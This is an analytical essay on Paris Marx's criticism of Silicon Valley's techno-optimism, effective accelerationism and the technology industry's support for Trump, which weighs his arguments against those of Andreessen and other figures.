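# Paris Marx on the Silicon Valley right, techno-optimism and Trump

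## Who is Paris Marx, and whom does he criticise?

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and writes the newsletter *Disconnect*. He has published two books, *Road to Nowhere* (2022) and *Hyperscale* (2026). On his website, Marx says he has lately turned his attention to the high cost of data centres and to technology billionaires' "open embrace of far-right politics". The investors and executives he criticises include some of the best known in American business, and many of them gave money or public support to Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election.

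Marx grew up in St. John's, Newfoundland, and still lives in the province. He took a master's degree in urban geography at McGill University in Montreal, where he studied Silicon Valley's efforts to transform how people move, according to his publisher's biography, Verso's *Paris Marx*. Both of his books reflect that training. They are about physical infrastructure, roads and railways in one and data centres in the other, and who decides where it goes.

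Marx's account of his career in *How I became a tech critic* starts in 2015, about three years before the public turned against the big technology companies. In an early piece, he attacked the Apple Watch, whose most exclusive version cost $10,000, as a sign that Apple was profiting from inequality. A year later he argued that the business model of the gig economy, in which people find work job by job through an app, depended on workers' desperation. It was his first article to find much of an audience. He was already critical of how companies used technology, but he still thought the public could one day take it over and use it for the common good, so technology itself need not be the main target. He no longer believes this and now calls himself a Luddite, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s because employers were using them to drive down wages.

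The change of mind matters for everything he has written since. Marx now holds that owners' aims go into the design of technology, so a society has to argue about what gets built in the first place rather than rely on a change of owner to fix it. The website of Tech Won't Save Us states as a principle that treating technology as separate from politics has consequences for everyone, and that the most vulnerable suffer most. It adds that the demands of capitalism, including controlling workers, limit the forms technology can take. The show asks how people might develop technology for the public good and does not reject technology as such.

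Marx's other starting point is that the industry's billionaires hide harmful realities behind "futures that never arrive", as he puts it in the introduction to *Disconnect*. His stock example is the Hyperloop, Musk's 2013 proposal to shoot passengers through low-pressure tubes at great speed, which Marx calls a scam meant to feed opposition to California's high-speed railway. Musk's motive is hard to establish from outside, but Marx describes the same pattern throughout his work: a company announces a wonderful future, the announcement weakens the case for a public project or a regulation, and the company's owners gain whether or not the company delivers that future. Jason Calacanis, a technology investor who hosts the *All-In* podcast with David Sacks, has called Marx "far, far too cynical", a remark Marx prints among his endorsements.

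The podcast began in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, and describes itself as left-wing. It had reached its 349th episode by October 2026, and The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, also carries it. A sales pitch for his second book, Rightsdesk's *Too Much Compute*, put the audience at 25,000 listeners an episode. Marx interviews a guest each week, so opinions on the show are not necessarily his.

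*Road to Nowhere* grew out of Marx's work on transport. According to New Books Network's *Paris Marx, "Road to Nowhere"*, the book follows the car industry and Silicon Valley until they merge in the early twenty-first century, and blames many of the results on policy decisions that favoured capital over the public. It particularly criticises Uber and Musk. *Hyperscale*, which came out on 20 October 2026, turns to the data centres behind the AI boom. It was longlisted for the *Financial Times* Business Book of the Year Award. In his post about the news, *Hyperscale is longlisted for an FT award*, Marx says of technology billionaires that anyone who wants a different future must "wrench power out of their hands".

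### The people he writes about

Most of these people are, or have been, venture capitalists. A venture capital firm collects money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies, and hopes to sell them at a large profit. The sale, or "exit", usually happens when the company lists its shares on the stock market or is bought by a bigger one. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, American funds raised a record $173 billion in 2022, but fundraising fell by 60 per cent in 2023. Rising interest rates and a shortage of exits contributed to the fall. Venture capitalists also have a direct interest in competition law, because regulators can block the takeovers that would let them sell their stakes.

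Marc Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and later founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z. Andreessen wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the text Marx criticises most. Both men signed the "Little Tech Agenda", a July 2024 policy statement in which they claim to speak for startups.

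Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He bought Twitter in 2022, and in early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's campaign to cut the federal bureaucracy. Marx wrote critically about him long before most journalists did.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, supported Trump as early as 2016. He is also the patron of J.D. Vance, who wrote the memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*, later became a senator for Ohio and is now vice-president. Marx traces their connection in *Silicon Valley's dangerous plan for a second Trump term*, a *Disconnect* essay of July 2024. Vance joined Thiel's firm Mithril Capital in the year his book came out. Thiel and his network put $100 million into Vance's venture capital firm in 2020, and Thiel then spent another $15 million on his Senate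 campaign.

David Sacks, another PayPal veteran turned venture capitalist, held a large fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in 2024 and became the White House "czar", or chief adviser, for AI and cryptocurrency. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks conflicts of interest in government, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he has extensive investments.

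The group is usually called the "tech right", a name that RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* tentatively credits to a 2023 post by Richard Hanania, a right-wing American commentator sympathetic to the group. In *Understanding the Tech Right*, Hanania named Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Sacks among its members and defined them as people who accept inequality, as the right does, and welcome change, as the left does. He thought "conservative" was the wrong word for them. He also conceded that the great majority of donations by technology employees go to Democrats, so the label fits some founders and investors but not the industry's workforce.

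People who agree on little else have accepted that Hanania was describing something real. In Unpopular Front's *Blood and the Machine*, John Ganz calls Hanania an open racist, but he also sees reactionary politics gaining ground in the industry and traces it to an authoritarian strain that observers had noticed years earlier. Balaji Srinivasan, a cryptocurrency investor whom Hanania counts as a member of the group, dislikes its name. In an interview that opens *Neither Left nor Right but Tech*, he argues that the group is to the right of the Democrats for now and could soon be to the left of the Republicans. Hanania (2024) recalled in *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken* that he had hoped the newcomers would make conservatives smarter, and admitted that he had not foreseen what right-wing circles would do to them.

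### The vocabulary of the dispute

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. Its followers call anyone who would slow things down a "decel", short for decelerationist. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, people who work on AI safety want to avoid the risk before acting, whereas accelerationists think people can only learn what the risks are by acting. The essay attributes e/acc's popularity to a broader feeling among technologists that public distrust of their whole industry had gone too far.

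Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if a trillion people may yet live, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average, more than most charities could hope to save today. Critics reply that such calculations can make almost any present suffering look small.

"AI doomer" is a critics' label for people who think advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The label had reached the White House by September 2026, judging by the headline of a report by Curi (2026), *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*. Marx is as critical of the doomers as he is of the accelerationists. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, Marx (2026) treats murderous AI as science fiction that serves AI companies by making their products look more powerful than they are and distracting regulators from present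 harms. He directs this charge at chief executives. It fits Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, less well, because someone who has left the company has less reason to advertise its products. A CNBC report, *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026), quotes Coxon as saying that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they see as a single tradition. Transhumanists want to overcome the limits of the human body through technology, and extropianism is an especially optimistic version of transhumanism from the 1990s. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and abruptly transform the world. Cosmists look forward to humanity spreading through the universe. Rationalism here means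 an online community that is devoted to clearer reasoning and pays close attention to AI. The other two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism. Hanania proposed the term "tech right" partly because he found the acronym ugly, but the two terms cover different people, since many effective altruists want strict rules for AI and have no sympathy for Trump.

### From the manifesto to autumn 2026

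- 16 October 2023: Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which ran, by the count of Fortune (2023), to 5,200 words.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.
- July 2024: Andreessen and Horowitz published the "Little Tech Agenda". The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, in a passage that Trump wrote himself, according to Horowitz, whom The New York Review of Books cites.
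- 13 to 21 July 2024: A gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally, Musk endorsed him, and Trump chose Vance as his running mate. Several other Silicon Valley billionaires declared their support within days, as Hendrix (2024), in *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump*, noted at the time.
- November and December 2024: Trump won the election and named Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.
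- 20 January 2025: Trump took office with a row of technology chief executives in attendance, and revoked Biden's order the same day.
- December 2025: Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.
- Spring 2026: Sacks left the post of AI czar for an advisory role outside the government.
- September 2026: Trump dismissed fears of a superintelligence that could threaten human existence as a hoax, as CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported. On 19 September he promised a new czar and an "AI force".
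- 4 October 2026: Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

Marx explains these events across several pieces. *The religion of techno-optimism*, published in Disconnect soon after the manifesto appeared, covers the ideology, and his July 2024 essay covers Trump. He has explained the part about AI less precisely. He comes closest to stating it in *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley*, a spring 2025 interview with Nguyen, where he lists the expansion of AI among the goals that the industry and the administration share.

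Marx argues that techno-optimism gives technology billionaires a justification for the power they already hold, and that their alliance with Trump protects that power from regulators, courts and competition authorities. The alliance benefits them in AI policy, because a government that shares their goal of expanding AI has little reason to restrain the companies building it.

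## What does Marx find wrong with techno-optimism and accelerationism?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marx criticises, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but he thinks only technology can sustain it indefinitely, because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He argues that free markets are the best way to produce it, because prices carry information that no central planner could collect. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase borrowed from the British philosopher Nick Land. Inventions lower prices, which leaves buyers with more money to spend, and their spending pays for more inventions. He expects this process to make goods as cheap as pencils and to support 50 billion people or more,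 some of them on other planets.

AI matters most in this scheme because Andreessen regards it as a universal problem solver. He argues that it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he calls deaths that result from slowing it down "a form of murder". He then lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies, "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He is especially angry about the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe, and blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power stations. Instead of footnotes, he gives readers the names of 56 "patron saints" to look up, including Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace, the fictional hero of an Ayn Rand novel and two anonymous leaders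 of e/acc. 404 Media noticed that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his own Twitter handle at the time.

The murder argument includes the deaths that delay would cause but not any that haste might cause. Meyer (2023) makes this objection in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* and asks who is seriously trying to slow down AI in medicine. Meyer does find a little truth in Andreessen's complaint, since a few prominent people, such as Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, see no good use for generative AI. But most of the people and ideas on the enemies list fall between Whittaker and Andreessen, and people who manage risk for a living are usually trying to make a technology work.

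### The industry's record

In his *Disconnect* essay *The religion of techno-optimism*, Marx replies that the industry has made these promises before. After the 2008 recession, it promised convenience and prosperity through smartphones, gig work and self-driving cars. He says inequality then grew, work became less secure, and a group of billionaires emerged who mistook their luck for superiority.

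Marx begins with Andreessen's "ultimate moral defense" of markets, which is that they draw people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions" into peaceful work. He finds this strange coming from Silicon Valley. He cites Malcolm Harris's history *Palo Alto*, according to which the valley's first silicon transistors went into Minuteman nuclear missiles, and adds that the Defense Department has long paid for technology that companies later repackaged for the public. He also points to Israel's use of AI to find more targets in Gaza. In a 2024 interview with The Real News Network, he went further and said that Silicon Valley exists because of government money from the Second World War and the Cold War.

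This mostly fails as an accusation of hypocrisy about war, because Andreessen says openly that America should be militarily strong and names national defence among the things that markets pay for. The history is a stronger objection to his economics. He gives the internet as an example of technology solving a human problem, yet it began as a government project, and Marx points out that it took the Clinton administration to privatise it. Andreessen also praises Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power stations by 2000. A president who sets such a target is doing central planning, which Andreessen calls "doomed to fail" in the same manifesto.

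Marx also criticizes the industry's record on productivity, the amount an economy produces for a given amount of work and materials. In the 2010s, he says, people in the industry predicted that AI and robots would wipe out huge numbers of jobs. That did not happen, and productivity grew at its lowest rate in decades. He gives no figures, but the measure is fair, because Andreessen himself judges technological progress by productivity growth. However, Andreessen, who names stagnation as an enemy, would say the slow decade shows how badly the economy needed more technology and fewer restraints. The 2010s are also not a good guide to what the far more capable AI systems built since then will do.

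Marx's charge about workers is better. Andreessen holds that markets pay people according to what they produce, so technology must raise wages by helping them produce more. Marx answers that managers at companies like Amazon and Uber used digital technology against their workers, and that other employers copied them. The political scientist Henry Farrell reaches a similar view in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They found, he explains, that new machines have sometimes enriched everyone and sometimes only the owners, depending on whether workers could organise and find allies. If that is right, Andreessen's claim about wages depends on a condition he has left out.

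### Belief and evidence

Marx also objects to the way Andreessen argues. Many of the manifesto's sentences begin with "we believe", and Marx reads this as a demand that the public put its faith in the barons of the industry. He cites the historian David Noble, who argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that technology and religion have always been merged. Noble wrote that people who expect machines to save them find it irrational, and even irreverent, to ask for evidence of the benefits.

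Other readers also noticed the manifesto's religious tone. Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" and compared Andreessen with the followers of Saint-Simon, who wanted an elite of French engineers to remake society in the nineteenth century. Friedrich Hayek, whom Andreessen names as a "patron saint", attacked that movement as a "religion of the engineers". In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, a December 2023 episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, Marx remarked that Andreessen praises markets for keeping people from starting religions in a text that reads like a creed. His guest, Émile Torres, conceded that calling an opponent's views a religion is usually a cheap shot, but thought it fair in this case because early transhumanists had openly proposed their ideas as a replacement for Christianity.

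Counting phrases proves less than it seems to, because any manifesto is a list of beliefs and Andreessen does offer some evidence. His best figure comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of the value it produces, which leaves 98 per cent for everyone else. That is a serious answer to the idea that innovation only enriches billionaires, but the figure is an average and doesn't show how society divides the 98 per cent. A warehouse worker whose employer buys software to speed up the line benefits from cheaper goods like everybody else but may still be worse off.

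Andreessen believes that more technology can solve every material problem, including those technology caused. Unlike the claim that technology raises wages, this belief can't be tested, because he can answer each failure by asking for more technology. Much of the manifesto depends on this belief, which Noble's description fits well.

Marx weakens his case by quoting carelessly. He reports that Andreessen believes in "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" and calls this a transhumanist nod to the revival of eugenics, but he leaves out the rest of the sentence, "into the kind of people who can advance technology." The section's heading, "Becoming Technological Supermen", gives Marx's reading some support, but Andreessen goes on to explain that he means technical education, practical skills and working in teams.

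### Marinetti and Land

Marx's most serious accusation concerns Andreessen's admiration for Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded Futurism, an Italian art movement that celebrated speed, machines and youth. Marinetti and many of his followers later supported Fascism. Andreessen lists him among the patron saints and, without naming him in the passage, offers "to paraphrase a manifesto of a different time and place". He then gives three sentences in quotation marks, ending with the demand that technology be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

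Marinetti was writing about art in *The Futurist Manifesto* of 1909. In the English version that Andreessen evidently used, the sentence begins, "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown." Andreessen replaced only the word "Poetry", which also appears in a second English translation, *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*. Marx missed the change. His essay attributes the altered sentence to Marinetti and misdates another line of the manifesto to 1919. The wrong date matters because Mussolini founded the Fascist movement in 1919, ten years after the manifesto.

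The correction does not help Andreessen much. He applied the language of violence to technology himself, and the Futurists would hardly have minded. *Publication of the Futurist Manifesto*, in History Today, reports that one of them named his daughters Propeller and Light. A reader of the original also could not easily miss Marinetti's wider aims. The line about poetry is the seventh of eleven articles. In the ninth he glorifies war, militarism and contempt for women, and in the tenth he wants to demolish museums and fight feminism.

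Whether quoting an author shows agreement with his politics depends on what the writer takes from him. Andreessen's list of saints also includes Bertrand Russell, a socialist, and nobody concludes that Andreessen is a socialist. He takes a mood from Marinetti, but the politics of his manifesto are quite different. He names authoritarianism as an enemy, says that liberal democracies protect liberty and peace, and holds that technology is open to people of every race, religion and sex. Marx's heading for this part of the essay, "Embrace of fascism", is stronger than the text supports. It is still fair to ask why Andreessen, with 56 names to choose from, recommended Marinetti without stating any reservation.

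Andreessen's use of Land is harder to defend, because Land supplied an idea and not just rhetoric. Land founded a philosophy collective at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. According to Spike, its members thought of technology and capitalism as a feedback loop that would carry the world to "either rapture or rupture". Marx stresses Land's later anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian writing, which influenced the far-right current known as the Dark Enlightenment.

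Andreessen keeps the feedback loop but drops the possibility that it ends badly. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recalls that Land described capitalism in 1993 as "an invasion from the future", whereas Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us". People who know Land's work well have found this almost comic. The notes to an episode of the philosophy podcast Acid Horizon say that the manifesto shows a failure to understand its own influences, and the episode's guest, Mattie Colquhoun, dismisses e/acc in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as old free-market optimism rebranded for the age of AI. Both are hostile to Andreessen, but their reading clears him of the worst of Marx's charge, because it makes him an ordinary believer in free markets who has read some unusual authors.

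### The case for Andreessen

Marx's argument is weakest on poverty. He dismisses the claim that growth lifts people out of it by mentioning "the growing hardship being experienced across the world", again without figures. The long-run evidence is heavily against him. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024) that 96 per cent of children now live to the age of 15, up from only half for most of history. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly everyone lived in what now counts as extreme poverty. With better crops and worldwide transport, famine now happens only where a government fails badly. Brennan, who writes from within the effective altruism community, knows of no lasting cure for poverty except economic growth.

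All of this supports growth and technology, and Marx, who wants technology that serves the public, could accept most of it. It supports Andreessen's hostility to regulation much less. Child mortality fell in countries that also built sewers at public expense, tested medicines before sale and banned child labour. Brennan's figures would support the manifesto's case against regulation only if progress came in spite of such measures, and Andreessen does not try to show that it did.

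Andreessen's denial that he is a utopian deserves more respect than it usually gets. He uses the word in the economist Thomas Sowell's sense, to mean someone whose plans require better people than the ones available. The denial holds up in that sense, because Andreessen thinks that markets work with selfish people, that change comes at the margin, and that people should test ideas in practice. Meyer and Torres find the denial implausible, and it does fail if a utopian is, as the word ordinarily means, someone who expects a nearly perfect future. Andreessen's world of nearly free goods and 50 billion people sounds like a utopia.

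### The physics of e/acc and the "family dispute"

Marx devoted the podcast episode with Torres to e/acc, which has a stranger foundation than Andreessen's economics. Its leaders, bayeslord and Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic), set out their reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when an outside source keeps feeding it energy. Under the right conditions, the matter tends to arrange itself to absorb more of that energy and release it as heat, which raises entropy, roughly the amount of unusable energy. From this they conclude that the universe favours life, because living things are good at using up energy, and favours intelligence even more.

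On this view, companies and states are larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful of them. The argument against regulation uses a theorem from genetics, by which a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Regulators reduce variety, so they slow the adaptation of the whole civilisation. The conclusion is that people should follow "the will of the universe" and speed the process up, even if intelligence ends up in machines instead of human bodies.

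On the podcast Torres explained the theory and made the obvious philosophical objection, that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, adds that infant death was natural too, and people rightly did not take that as a reason to accept it. The post's objections to the physics are more damaging. England's result applies to a system with surroundings that absorb its heat and an outside force that drives it. The Earth qualifies because the sun drives it, but the universe as a whole has nothing outside it to drive it. Even where the result applies, giving off energy is only one of four terms in England's equation. Mercury absorbs and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, and nothing lives there. On this view, the equation is sound but cannot predict the future of civilisation.

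Torres mainly argued that e/acc and its declared enemies, the AI doomers, are closely related. Both look forward to superhuman AI, merging with machines and filling space with an enormous civilisation. They disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone first, whether the state should step in to prevent that, and, a little, what the future is for. Longtermists want as much happiness or other value as possible, while e/acc supporters want to use as much energy as possible. On a map five feet wide, Torres said, the two would be an inch apart. Researchers in AI ethics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised groups, would be three feet away. Torres added that neither e/acc nor the doomers had much to say about the use of AI in Gaza.

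These were Torres's arguments, though Marx called them "incredibly insightful". On the Tech Won't Save Us episode, Marx himself thought e/acc was made for memes, to sort people into friends and enemies. He saw all these philosophies as a "view from the top of the pyramid", held by people who had won at capitalism and wanted to stay there. As an example of the desire for more energy, he mentioned Jeff Bezos, who says humanity must choose between rationing on Earth and a trillion people in space colonies. Andreessen's word "decel" covers both doomers and Luddites, so Marx told listeners to decide which they wanted to be, and recommended the Luddites.

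The people Torres puts in the family have objected. Brennan grants that Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the doomers, share assumptions that outsiders would find odd, such as that human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon become very strange. But Republicans and Democrats, Brennan says, would look just as alike to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and free speech. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. *Against TESCREALISM* argues more bluntly that a critic can discredit anything by grouping it with bad things.

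Torres describes the shared worldview well, but the map leaves out what each side wants governments to do. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that slowing it amounts to murder. An inch on the map understates that difference for anyone drafting a law. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres close to Yudkowsky on policy and far from Andreessen.

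### Who should solve the problem?

Andreessen also argues that AI regulation would protect big companies from competition. In July 2023 Fortune quoted him as saying that these companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", with rules so complicated that only a firm with fleets of lawyers could enter the business. He and Horowitz returned to this theme in the Little Tech Agenda. Marx responded on the podcast that Andreessen is a venture capitalist, who loses out if Google and Microsoft already own the market. That explains why Andreessen cares, but it does not show that he is wrong. Large companies can often bear the cost of a rule better than small ones, and Marx, who dislikes monopolies at least as much as Andreessen does, has reason to worry about this too. A rule that applies only to the largest developers could address the problem, and an investor in small companies would have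 no commercial reason to object to it.

Marx's broader objection, he told The Real News Network in 2024, is that the industry turns political problems into technical ones. He said that people in technology respond to questions about housing or the climate by proposing an invention, preferably made by a private company with some public money, where a government might build public housing or stand up to the oil companies. Investors then make the decision instead of voters. Andreessen comes close to confirming Marx's objection when he calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and offers to invent a solution to any problem the reader can name.

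Marx is surely right about housing. Builders have long known how to put up a block of flats, but local opposition stops them in much of California. A reader commenting on Farrell's essay recalls a report, by Vice and The Atlantic, that Andreessen himself tried to stop his home town of Atherton from allowing just over 100 such homes. Climate change supports Marx's argument less well. Solar power has improved enormously since 2021, as Brennan notes, and cheap solar panels make it easier for a government to take on the oil companies, because voters no longer have to choose between clean and affordable power.

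## Why, in Marx's account, did technology leaders back Trump?

Marx argues that technology billionaires wanted protection from regulators and courts, and a way into industries that had so far resisted them. He makes this argument in *Silicon Valley's dangerous plan for a second Trump term*, a Disconnect essay he wrote in the week of July 2024 when Trump chose Vance as his running mate. Marx says the billionaires spent most of a year on other candidates who might beat Biden before "finally reaching the inevitable embrace of Donald Trump".

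### The money and the running mate

Marx says in the essay that Musk had pledged $45 million a month to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election. The figure came from the Wall Street Journal. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Reverses Course on Pledge to Donate $45 Million a Month* recounts that Musk mocked the report with a meme, then answered "Yeah" to a post that said he was pledging $180 million, and later denied the pledge in an interview. In August, Marx told The Real News Network that nobody knew how much Musk was really giving.

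Musk at first gave less than the reported monthly rate, then far more. He gave his own committee, America PAC, about $75 million between July and September, or $25 million a month, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk has given $75 million, so far, to put Donald Trump* (2024). He then gave it $43.6 million in the first half of October, Fortune (2024) reported. Thadani, Morse and Reston, in *Elon Musk donated $288 million in 2024 election, final tally shows*, put his spending on Trump and other Republicans at $288 million or more. Wright and Leeds-Matthews, in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, used the same filings and put the total slightly higher. Both totals exceed the pledge he had denied making by over $100 million.

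Andreessen and Horowitz gave Trump much less. Each donated $2.5 million to a super PAC that supported him, and Horowitz later promised a donation in support of Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. Their firm, a16z, was spending far more on political support for cryptocurrency. Karpf (2024) reports in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that a16z had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, the crypto industry's main committee. Fairshake spent $10 million opposing one Democrat, Katie Porter, in a primary. This spending gives Marx good reason to look at the firm's investments before its philosophy.

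Marx regards Vance as Thiel's route into the White House. Vance heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011 and, Marx says, credits Thiel with his conversion to Christianity. Marx also says that Thiel and his network put $100 million into Vance's firm. The New York Review of Books confirms that Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's Senate race and adds that Sacks gave $1 million. Thiel had not donated to Trump's 2024 campaign and had said that the first Trump administration was "crazier" than he expected. Marx nevertheless told The Real News Network that Thiel's money was "still at work". That was a stretch if applied to new donations to Trump, but Marx was right about influence, because Thiel, Sacks and Musk all lobbied Trump to pick Vance.

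Vance also had a reputation as a critic of big technology companies. He had praised Lina Khan, who brought antitrust cases against some of them as Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and he wanted to break up Google. Marx calls this reputation misleading and predicts that Vance would expand the industry's power while pressing social media platforms to suppress left-wing users. Vance said he wanted to break up Google because it was "an explicitly progressive technology company", which fits Marx's reading better than it fits a general dislike of monopoly.

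### The Little Tech Agenda

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) use "Little Tech" to mean startups. They argue that startups face incumbents with better-known brands, more customers and more money. They also extend Andreessen's complaint about regulatory capture, in which big companies use regulation to keep out newcomers, to other industries. They say this leads to stagnation. Productivity now grows more slowly than it did before the 1970s, despite fifty years of computers, and when an economy barely grows, one group can gain only at another's expense. Startups lose out because they are not represented in Washington as big companies are. Andreessen and Horowitz therefore promise to support any politician, of either party, who supports startups.

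Marx doesn't believe that they mean it, and goes through their demands to show why.

Their angriest complaint is about a tax on unrealised capital gains, the rise in value of assets the owner hasn't sold. Biden had proposed a minimum income tax of 25 per cent on households worth more than $100 million, counting such gains as income. Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen called this "the final straw" on the podcast in which he and Horowitz endorsed Trump. A founder may own shares that investors value at $200 million but have very little cash, so he would have to keep selling shares to pay the tax. Andreessen concluded that nobody would start companies any more and that venture capital would end. Marx replies that the tax would "just make them pay a more reasonable tax rate", but this ignores the cash problem. The New York Review of Books makes a better case for Marx's suspicion. Venture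 capitalists usually decide what a private company is worth and benefit from a high figure, whereas under Biden's plan the tax authorities would have decided. The plan also had no chance of passing Congress.

Andreessen and Horowitz object that regulators were stopping big companies from buying startups. Marx doubts that their objection has much to do with helping startups. Founders often do want to sell, and the rewards can be enormous, as when Facebook paid $22 billion for WhatsApp in 2014. But a purchase like that also removes a possible rival. A venture capitalist wants the giants to be weak enough for some startups to beat and rich enough to buy the others, so Andreessen can attack Google's dominance and defend its right to buy startups without feeling any contradiction.

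They complain that regulators used investigations and threats to cripple crypto, a new industry, and pressed banks to drop its founders. On the podcast they added that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was making policy case by case. Marx thinks the agencies were cracking down on fraud, and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in 2022 is a strong example. But it is fair to ask whether an agency should make rules through lawsuits, even in an industry full of fraud. Some Democrats also had doubts. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, backed a bill to help banks hold crypto for their clients, but Biden vetoed it. The critics of the regulators also have a stake in the industry. In *Silicon Valley’s shift from blue to red is a mirage*, Markoff and Siegel count more than 150 crypto-related companies in a16z's portfolio.

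Andreessen and Horowitz also say that the Pentagon favours large, established contractors, and they want new companies to rebuild the military around AI and autonomous weapons. Marx answers that the Pentagon was already changing. SpaceX was not an established contractor when it won its first major contracts. Investors seem to have seen the change too, since a record 356 aerospace and defence companies raised venture capital in 2023. a16z holds a stake in one firm already in the business, Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and surveillance towers.

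In health care, education and housing, the two men blame high prices on incumbents who have captured their regulators. Marx expects deregulation to remove rules that protect workers and the public, and compares the argument to what Uber used to say about taxis before it took over their business. He offers no explanation of his own for the prices, but he is more persuasive on jobs. The two men promise millions of middle-class jobs from factories rebuilt around automation and AI, and Marx responds, as he did to the manifesto, by citing the industry's record of using technology against its workers. He also suspects that their proposed environmental reform, which they say is for nuclear power, would become a way around environmental rules in general, though nothing in their text confirms this.

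Finally, they want the whole government to promote American technology companies abroad, against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". Marx argues that Silicon Valley encouraged the campaign against Chinese companies such as Huawei because regulators would find it harder to restrain an industry that the country needed for its defence. That may well be right, but it cannot explain a preference for Trump, since Marx himself told The Real News Network that Biden had continued and accelerated Trump's policy on China.

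Marx concludes that the document is "more of an a16z agenda", the work of two rich investors who want to protect their wealth and influence as more of society turns against them. Karpf had said much the same a few days earlier, calling it "just a VC wish list". The document supports them both, because Andreessen and Horowitz complain that incumbents try to "strangle startup competition in the cradle" but never ask for antitrust action against those incumbents. Markoff and Siegel recall that young Silicon Valley companies could use the transistor, invented at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, only because of an antitrust settlement in 1956. A lobby for startups would probably want more cases like that. The only antitrust policy the two investors mention is one that was costing them sales, and they want to stop it.

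Much of what they want would still help founders, and self-interested people can be right about a policy. Marx explains well whom the agenda serves first. Broadband Breakfast went further and advised anyone wondering how Trump would govern to study the agenda before anything his campaign had said.

### Were they always like this?

Marx does not think technology leaders changed their minds very much. He told The Real News Network that people treat Musk's politics as completely new, although "these ideas have been around for a very long time", and that Thiel was already expressing similar ones as a student at Stanford. Technology leaders used to call themselves libertarians, he said, and had no objection to minority rights as long as taxes and regulation stayed low. Then they became some of the richest people in the world, attracted more scrutiny, and began to demand more. He granted that some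 of this was new, including how outspoken Musk had become. Maximillian Alvarez, one of his interviewers, went further and said this was "not so much" a shift to the right as a revelation of what Silicon Valley had always been, and Marx did not object.

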